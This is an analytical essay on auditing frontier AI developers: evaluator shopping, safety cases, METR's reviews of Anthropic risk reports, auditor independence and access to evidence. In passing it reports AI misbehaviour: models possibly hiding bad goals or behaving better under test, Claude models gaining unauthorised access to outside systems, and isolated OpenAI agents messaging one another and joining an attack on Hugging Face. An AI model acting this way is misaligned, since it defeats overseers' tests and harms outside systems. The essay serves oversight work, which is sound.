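In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In King's summary, the government would set objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete on how best to achieve them. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 both use a version of this by letting IVOs propose their own methods.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, presents independent verification as a way to separate the company that builds an AI system from those who test it and those who set the standard. The FRONTIER Act would only partly separate testers from standard-setters. The bill sets the objective, but an IVO that chooses how to estimate benefits and probabilities would largely determine who passes.

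An applicant for a licence under the bill would submit its methods, a procedure for prescribing corrections, and a way of keeping up with new technology. Expert panels on particular risks would advise the Under Secretary on whether to grant the licence. Once licensed, the IVO would apply its approved method to the developers that hire it. An auditor without a licence could get some of the same benefit by publishing its method before taking on a client, so that nobody could accuse it of adjusting the method to fit the result.

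The main worry is that developers will choose the method that is easiest to pass. Anthropic (2026), in policy proposals from June, calls this "evaluator shopping". This can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the true yearly risk from Birch's model is 5%, and five approved methods put it at 2.5%, 4.5%, 5%, 6% and 7%. The methods are right on average, but Birch can hire the IVO whose method gives 2.5%. With a $40 billion benefit and a $1 trillion loss, Birch passes, although the other four IVOs would have failed it.

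Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. If Birch were randomly assigned one of the five IVOs, its chance of passing would fall from certain to one in five, but the result would still depend on which IVO it happened to get.

The FRONTIER Act would also give IVOs a reason to avoid lenient methods. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless it had recommended adequate corrections and the developer had failed to make them. This threat is weaker for rare catastrophes, because years might pass before anyone discovered that a method was too lenient.

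A regulator could find some of the differences sooner by having every applicant work through the same invented case before licensing. The 2.5% estimate would then stand out and the applicant would have to explain it, though the explanation might be good, since outliers are sometimes right.

### Comparing the plan with the strictest competitor's

An auditor can challenge a developer's threshold without choosing a number by comparing it with other developers' thresholds. For each danger, the auditor finds the strictest threshold and mitigations in any developer's plan, and asks the developer being audited to justify anything weaker. For biological weapons, Birch would have to explain why it worries only about people with no training when Alder also worries about science graduates. The auditor needs the published plans and, if possible, evidence that the stricter company follows its own plan.

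Studies that grade plans already make such comparisons, and their results show that an auditor may have little to work with. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that five leading developers had published or updated fuller plans, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds and "clear decision authority". If no competitor has a good rule on some point, comparing a plan with the strictest rule won't help the auditor much.

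A company can also abandon the strictest practice. Until February 2026, an auditor could have used Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause as a benchmark for other companies. Anthropic then dropped the commitment, which lowered the benchmark even though the danger hadn't decreased. The institute has urged Anthropic to reverse that decision. An auditor could allow for such changes by including plans from the past few years in the comparison and asking developers to justify anything weaker than the strictest of them.

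Comparing plans one clause at a time can mislead an auditor. A company with excellent filters might reasonably allow more people to use a model than a company with poor ones, and the strictest clauses from every plan might make little sense together. If a clause is laxer than its counterpart in another plan, that is a good reason to demand an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the plan is inadequate.

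### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have had to write them for decades. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each one. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is strong and whether the main claim could still be false if all the smaller ones were true.

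Birch's main claim would be that it can release its model without extra safeguards and keep the risk of a biological attack acceptably low. To support this, it would have to argue that the model can't guide an untrained person through the whole process, that its testers drew out the model's full abilities, and that helping science graduates adds little risk. Birch's test logs may support the first two claims. Its threshold depends on the third, but Birch has no evidence for it, and a compliance audit wouldn't examine it.

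Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 is close to a safety case. It examines eight ways the model's autonomous actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as by poisoning the training data of its successors. For all eight, Anthropic relies on four general claims about the model's goals and abilities.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about one of the report's four claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also wanted the report to state a missing assumption, that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with less thorough safeguards. If one did, Anthropic's argument would be weaker for future models.

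Because the developer chooses which dangers to discuss and what evidence to present, a well-organised safety case can still leave out the most important danger. An auditor can guard against this by listing the ways a catastrophe could happen before reading the developer's list. The auditor also needs a view on acceptable risk, since a risk described as "very low but not negligible" would reassure some readers and alarm others.

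### What outside reviews of risk reports have found

Anthropic wants the law to require developers of the most capable models to publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it publicly. The evaluator would consider whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is rigorous, and whether its redactions are appropriate and make a difference. The evaluator would also say whether it disagrees with any key claims, especially about the overall level of risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic also proposes a useful test: someone who reads only the public version should reach much the same conclusion about risk as someone with all the information.

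METR has published reviews like this since October 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In its 2026 reviews of the reports on Opus 4.6, METR identified the main claims and rated the information and reasoning behind each one. It then said whether it agreed with each claim, also drawing on outside evidence. It called a problem "critical" only if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. It found no critical problems in either review.

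In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so METR noted that the answer alone couldn't distinguish a chance near 0% from one near 50%. These were estimates of whether the model could replace a researcher, not of the risk of catastrophe, but an auditor who has to distinguish a 3% risk from a 6% one would need much finer evidence.

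Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR later removed this criticism from its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

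METR also questioned whether it was enough to argue, as Anthropic did, that the model couldn't fully automate research. METR said AI could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the overall direction. This objection would apply however carefully Anthropic ran its survey, and an auditor checking only compliance would have had no reason to raise it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some problems as critical. An auditor who has to decide before a model's release has no evidence from public use, so the developer's own evidence matters more.

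A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion about risk while doubting its finding on whether a threshold has been crossed. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

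*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

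Outsiders couldn't check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but outsiders couldn't see that evidence to find out whether they would interpret it differently.

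Some reviews are much less thorough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had raised its risk rating in that section because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An auditor should count the more cautious rating in the company's favour.

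Reviewers can also check whether a developer's tests have kept up with its models. MCNAIR reviewed how Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic assumed that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, so the remaining question was whether it could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for this higher level dated from the May release of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders and run more evaluations involving people.

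Reviewers still depend heavily on the developer. For example, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, and Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it didn't. Even so, reviewers have found a miscounted answer, missing assumptions and a threshold that a company may already have crossed. For now, reviews like these may be the most practical way to assess adequacy, because a reviewer can identify weak reasoning without first settling how much risk is acceptable.

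### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

If auditors judge adequacy, they may end up making rules that nobody elected them to make. According to the committee analysis of SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce had a similar concern about the standards commission in an earlier draft of the bill. It feared "quasi-regulatory standards" that bypassed the usual safeguards, such as public comment and court review. A private auditor's method could raise the same problem, with even less public control.

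In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) argues that whoever defines the benchmark for how much AI speeds up its own development "defines what counts as dangerous". Khan worries mainly about developers, who would help the government design the measurements and supply much of the data. But an IVO that writes its own method would have similar power.

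One option in Anthropic's June proposals would increase independent evaluators' power. To prevent overreach, it would bar a government agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, but let the agency act if an independent evaluator found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. A private evaluator's judgement could then have more legal force than the government's.

The usual reply is that someone already sets the level of risk, as Birch did when it chose its threshold, and that the people who might die in a biological attack had no say in it. An auditor who calls the threshold too high is disputing a private judgement that Birch has already made. This reply answers the claim that compliance audits are neutral about risk, since in practice they leave the developer's choice in place, but it doesn't show that an auditor has any better right to choose.

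The objection is stronger when an auditor's opinion has legal consequences. If a public review criticises Birch's threshold, Birch can disagree, and readers can weigh both arguments. If the same opinion could block a release, the auditor would be regulating Birch, and it would be fair to expect public comment and a right of appeal.

Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic describes government evaluation as the ideal. More accountable people would then decide whether a plan is adequate, provided the government could hire enough experts. But officials would still have to choose an acceptable level of risk and defend it.

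It would be better if a public body set the acceptable level of risk after consultation, and auditors estimated whether each developer meets it. Until that happens, an auditor can report the two judgements separately. For Birch, the auditor could write that the estimated yearly risk is 3%, with a plausible range of 1% to 8%, and that the plan is adequate if society accepts a 10% risk but not if it accepts only one in 10,000. Readers who disagree about acceptable risk could still use the estimate.

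## Appointing, paying and supervising the auditor

Until a public body sets an acceptable level of risk, auditors have to fill gaps in the criteria with their own judgement. In Illinois, the developer also chooses and pays its own auditor.

### Why loose criteria make bias harder to see

Suppose Birch's plan requires staff to finish a biology evaluation before each release. Anyone with the file can compare the evaluation and release dates, so an auditor who misreported them would run a real risk of getting caught. Now suppose the plan requires "appropriate" safeguards, and honest auditors would split evenly on whether Birch's filters qualify. An auditor who says they do just to keep the client writes the same report as one who believes it. If a second auditor disagrees, that shows only that the question was close.

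Bias might still show up as a pattern in the auditor's decisions. An honest auditor facing ten evenly balanced questions would decide all ten in the client's favour about one time in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), so that record would look suspicious. With three such questions the chance is one in eight, so three decisions for the client would be weak evidence of bias. An auditor of frontier developers may have only one or two clients and a few close calls a year, and outsiders can't count the close calls unless the auditor lists them.

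Even an honest auditor who wants next year's contract can talk themselves into the conclusion the developer wants. This bias is hard to detect after an audit, so it makes sense to remove the incentives for it beforehand.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to appoint, pay and supervise auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions during the year and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years.

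In that half, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random sample of sites and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The reforms made a false pass about 80% less likely, which would reduce that figure to roughly 6%.

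Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, this modest drop would move an average factory to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop, probably because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

Many auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it. Licensing hadn't kept them honest, since they already needed the regulator's approval to work as auditors. Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

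### What would carry over to AI developers

Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A state could charge each developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. Illinois will charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering its Act, according to Latham & Watkins, but not to pay auditors. Setting the auditors' fees would be harder, because fees that are too low lead to superficial audits and there is little experience of what a thorough audit costs.

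Random assignment could help even with about five developers, because Birch couldn't drop an auditor who found problems. But if only three firms are qualified and one has advised Birch, only two could be assigned to it. Birch might also object to showing its secrets to a firm that could be working at Alder a year later. Assignments lasting several years would ease that worry and give auditors time to learn the company's systems. Even then, an auditor could still hope for consulting work from Birch or access to its models for research.

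Illinois requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, but section 10(d) doesn't seem to prevent the developer from letting a neutral body choose the auditor. A developer that wanted a more credible report could offer to do this without waiting for a new law.

Re-checks would work for facts. A second team could compare the dates again or rerun an evaluation on the same saved version of the model, but it has no instrument for measuring whether safeguards were "appropriate". Bonuses for accuracy have the same limitation, since someone has to know the right answer to award them. Gujarat's researchers could also average over hundreds of readings, whereas chance could strongly affect the results of a handful of plan audits.

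Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which is close to a re-check. Even the possibility of this extra assessment might make an assessor more careful.

The most important difference is that Gujarat's factories couldn't change the emission limits. Once a factory could no longer get a false reading, it had to cut its emissions or risk a penalty, whereas a developer that can no longer get a false finding of compliance can rewrite its plan. The Gujarat reforms address dishonest auditing but would do little about a lenient plan.

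### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

A certifier can also miss a serious problem because its mandate doesn't require the checks that would reveal it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required an outside body to approve the implants' design file and the company's quality system before sale. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved both. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files.

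TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. During those years it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had to examine the design file, audit the quality system and make periodic visits. It had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine business records or test the products. But if it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of whether the certifier owed patients compensation to national law.

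PIP deliberately deceived its certifier. Wider duties for the certifier might have exposed the fraud, even if more independence would not have. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. Similarly, an auditor of a safety plan could compare Birch's account of its tests with records that the safety team doesn't control, such as computing logs, and sometimes choose what to check without telling Birch in advance.

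### How the independence rules compare

The Illinois Act, the July FRONTIER Act and two enacted California laws all contain rules on auditors, but they all leave the developer to choose and pay the auditor. The last two columns separate the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance auditor from the licensed IVO that would judge adequacy.

| | Illinois SB 315, section 10(d) | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
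|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Banned in either direction | Banned if likely to impair independence | Agency considers conflicts before designation | Banned in either direction | Must show independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations |
| Fees that depend on the result | Banned | No express ban | Banned | Banned | Left to regulations |
| Moving between auditor and developer | No rule | No job talks during the audit; one-year wait for some former staff of the developer | No express rule | No rule | Left to regulations |
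| Permission to work | None needed | Registration from 2029 | Optional designation | None needed | Federal licence |
| Discipline | None specified | Removal from the registry | Suspension or termination of designation | None specified | Loss of licence |

The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest". The ban clearly excludes a firm that owns shares in Birch. It is less clear whether it covers a firm that sells Birch a lot of consulting, or one whose lead auditor owns Birch shares. The audit report has to list the personnel's conflicts of interest, so readers should at least learn about the lead auditor's shares unless Birch can justify redacting them.

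Banning result-based fees also has limited effect when the developer chooses the auditor. Birch can pay this year's auditor in full, whatever the findings, and hire a more lenient one next year.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a page with the bill's successive texts, has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not evaluate controls that it designed or operated for the developer. If Birch pays a firm to write its incident procedures, that firm can't audit them. An auditor also can't assign anyone to Birch's audit who, as a Birch employee in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited.

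Earlier drafts made an auditor wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the developer, but the enacted version only forbids seeking, negotiating or accepting one while taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report on Birch and apply for a job there days later. American rules for financial auditing are stricter about senior jobs. Since 2002, an accounting firm generally can't audit a public company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year.

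From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by California's AB 1405 without registering. The law covers audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, which presumably means California law, so an audit commissioned only to satisfy Illinois law might fall outside it. Auditors register by filing information, including the standards they use, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

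Anyone can report misconduct, and the law protects the auditor's employees if they do. The state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

According to the chaptered text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, SB 813 requires the agency to account for conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses in its procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. Designated IVOs must also report relevant funding changes each year. Since designation is optional, an auditor that lost it could apparently keep working without the title, at least if it stayed on the AB 1405 registry.

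The FRONTIER Act would set its strictest rules for IVOs. Regulations would require them to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leadership for independence. An IVO would lose its licence if its application plan was misleading, if it failed to follow that plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or if a change compromised its independence from the industry. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't privately ask it to soften a finished report. The yearly compliance auditor would need no licence and would not be subject to any of these rules.

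### What Anthropic's draft bill would require

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's federal bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

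Evaluators could certify themselves, and Hashim notes that the draft would never allow the department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's old system gives some support to this prediction, even though its auditors, unlike these evaluators, needed official approval.

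Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's June proposals, calls for at least one "qualified" independent evaluator per developer. The proposals also included random assignment of evaluators. Under the draft bill, evaluators decide for themselves whether they are qualified.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft didn't include everything the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that anyone who circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what they are asking for. That seems right, especially for rules on evaluators, which would be hard to tighten later if the law kept the department from setting standards.

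There is a reasonable case for simple registration, because licensing takes time and a shortage of licensed IVOs could hold up the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments. A law could let evaluators register at first and require licences after a fixed date, which would address the delay without making self-certification permanent.

### Who could do the audits

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to significantly shrink the pool of candidate auditors in the short term. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. The firm suggests looking at companies that already do cybersecurity or SOC 2 work and could add AI expertise before 2028.

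Demand for auditors may grow faster than supply. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. With the yearly Illinois audit, each developer would need four reports a year, or 20 for five developers, although the same work might satisfy both requirements.

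The necessary tests are also immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of simply funding government testing because "the tests don't exist yet". Competition may well produce better tests, but until then a licensing official would have to judge applicants partly on untried methods.

The people best able to judge Birch's biology evaluations have often built similar ones at an AI company, or depend on such companies for access to models. Strict rules on independence could exclude most of them. AB 1405's one-year wait applies only to former employees of the developer under audit, so someone who left Alder last month could audit Birch immediately. That person would know where to look for problems, but might still own Alder shares and benefit from a report that harmed Birch's reputation. The FRONTIER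 Act would require an IVO to be independent of the whole industry, which might leave hardly anyone to license if the Under Secretary interpreted it very strictly.

Different audits need different mixes of AI expertise and independence from the industry. Checking dates, access lists and approvals takes little knowledge of AI, so someone with no ties to the industry can lead a compliance audit and bring in specialists for the technical questions. Illinois allows this, since an auditor can meet part of the competence requirement through experience contracting with frontier safety experts. The lead auditor should choose those specialists rather than accept a list from Birch.

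Judging whether Birch's threshold is low enough takes much more specialist knowledge, and a complete outsider could easily be misled. It may be worth accepting an adequacy assessor with some past connection to the industry if they disclose it, hold no shares in any developer and don't rely on Birch for future work. A second specialist, chosen by someone other than Birch, could review the assessor's reasoning before the report comes out.

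## Getting the access and evidence an audit needs

Even a competent, independent auditor has to get nearly all of its evidence from Birch. The company holds the test results, access logs, meeting minutes and the model, and it decides who enters the building. The evidence the auditor requests and receives limits what it can honestly say.

### Matching the evidence to the promise

Suppose Birch's plan promises a biology evaluation before every release, and Birch hands the auditor a slide giving the latest score as 31%. The auditor can't verify the score from the slide alone, but could recalculate it from the raw results, meaning every question, answer and grade. The test settings would show how many attempts the model got and which tools it could use, and so how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. If Birch kept the exact version it tested, the auditor could also rerun the evaluation.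 These checks catch different problems. Recalculating the score, for example, won't reveal that staff tested a weaker version than the one they released.

The table matches common kinds of promise to the evidence they need.

| Promise | Evidence to ask for | The most an auditor can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate each model before release | Raw results, test settings, and a chance to rerun the test on the same saved version | The company recorded a result |
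| Put safeguards on the model | Direct use of the model as customers get it, and of a version without the safeguards | The company has described some safeguards |
| Secure the model's weights | Access logs, configuration records, and tests in which specialists try to break in | The company has a security policy |
| Have named people approve each release | Minutes and papers from the time, and interviews with those who took part | Someone signed an approval |
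| Control internal use | Records of which versions ran inside the company, when, for whom and with what safeguards | Nothing about internal use; any conclusion covers released models only |

The auditor needs access to a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. Otherwise, when the model gives a useless answer to a dangerous question, the auditor can't tell whether a filter worked or the model was unable to answer.

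Minutes and interviews work best together. People write minutes knowing that others will read them, so they may record an awkward discussion only as "the committee considered the results". The person who ran the tests can tell the auditor whether the committee saw any worrying results.

Deployment records also cover models that never reach the public. In the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it hadn't intended for production. An auditor working from a list of released products wouldn't have known this model existed.

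Some evidence disappears if nobody asks for it in time. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from running the model. An auditor should therefore agree with the developer at the start of the year which model versions, logs and messages the developer will keep, and how the auditor could use a model that the developer has restricted access to.

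### Checking that the records are complete

A developer can hand over incomplete records in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that this scan had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

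Anthropic deserves credit for the wider search and for publishing the mistake. But if it had given an auditor only the first 141,000 transcripts, the auditor could have read every one and still missed the fourth incident.

An auditor can find such gaps by picking some jobs that look like evaluations from Birch's computing logs and asking for the file on each. A job without a file might have an innocent explanation, but the auditor would know to ask for one.

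### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels run from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Access and duration | Confidence | Position in January 2026 |
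|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period, mostly on one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Findings about that system, if the company's information is right | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Findings about risks across the company as well | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
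| AAL-3 | Broader access to systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Higher than AAL-2, though the auditor can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Under one proposal, an auditor's access could include the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. How much of this an auditor needs would depend on the audit's scope and the level it aims for. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

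AAL-1 may fall short of what Illinois will require from 2028. An AAL-1 audit deals mainly with one system, but the Illinois auditor must report on the developer's compliance with section 10 and assess its internal controls in detail. That seems closer to AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a goal. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to do work that nobody in the field has done routinely.

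### What the law entitles an auditor to see

Illinois and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both give auditors a right of access, but they word it differently.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can see | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same list, with materials unredacted |
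| When | Not stated | In good time | In good time, on request |
| Unredacted versions of published documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits the developer may impose | Security protocols, including on-site review and limits on notes and copying | The same | Reasonable protocols "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Whether the report must disclose limits on access | Not expressly, but it must describe the information reviewed | The same | Yes, if they are material |

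The Illinois General Assembly text mentions neither personnel nor systems. "Materials" naturally covers documents and data, but stretching it to cover an interview with the head of safety or a login to the model is harder to justify. An auditor could argue that the Act implies such access, because the report has to assess how the company has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for compliance. An organisation chart can show that someone has a title, but hardly whether colleagues listen when that person objects to a release. Naming interviews and system access in the contract would be safer than arguing about the meaning of "materials" during the audit.

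The audit clause also doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary". If Birch thinks summary scores are enough and the auditor wants raw results, the auditor can negotiate, report that its access was limited, or withdraw. A contract could require such disputes to go to a neutral expert within a few days, because a developer can otherwise win most of them by waiting for the deadline.

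The state may not be able to check what the auditor saw. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep that version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to hold some.

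The U.S. House of Representatives text is firmer but inconsistent. One clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If the second clause applies to audit reports, as it appears to, a federal official could check whether the redactions were fair.

### How security rules can hollow out an audit

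Developers have good reasons to restrict auditors' access. A list of tricks that defeat a model's filters would help anyone trying to misuse the model, and a rival could learn a lot from training records. Storing this material on an auditor's laptop also creates one more place it could be stolen from.

The same restrictions can leave an auditor with very little evidence. Suppose Birch puts 300 evaluation files in a supervised room, gives the auditor two eight-hour days and forbids notes. That allows about three minutes per file. Without notes, the auditor would have to remember a date from the twelfth file when it reached the two-hundredth. Illinois expressly permits on-site review and limits on note-taking. Birch could call this full access, and the auditor would struggle to show that anything was missing.

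A ban on keeping notes also makes the auditor's conclusion hard to defend if someone challenges it a year later. Auditors normally keep working papers so that another auditor can see what they relied on, and Illinois requires the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

Birch can protect its secrets while preserving the evidence. It could let the auditor take notes, then check them for secrets before they leave the building and record anything it removes. It could also store the evidence itself, while the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing only part of the audit team the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

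Another proposal is to have AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could help, but the auditor would need to control the AI's instructions and compare some summaries with the originals. Otherwise the auditor might be relying on Birch's own model to describe Birch's records.

The auditor can ask of every restriction whether a lighter one would protect the same secret. The FRONTIER Act's "narrowly tailored" rule for IVOs is much the same test, and an auditor in Illinois could write that test into the contract.

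### What METR saw at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the access its investigators had. It covers the Hugging Face attack, in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

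OpenAI gave the auditors about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The auditors also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

The technology news site The Decoder reported that METR had earlier listed what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The table compares that list with what METR got.

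| What METR said investigators would need | What METR got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that ran the rest |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope, along with how the behaviour arose in training |

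METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data and often got it. The first visit was meant to last two days and covered about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To estimate what was still missing, METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. An audit contract should allow return visits, because auditors often can't know what to ask for until they have seen the first batch.

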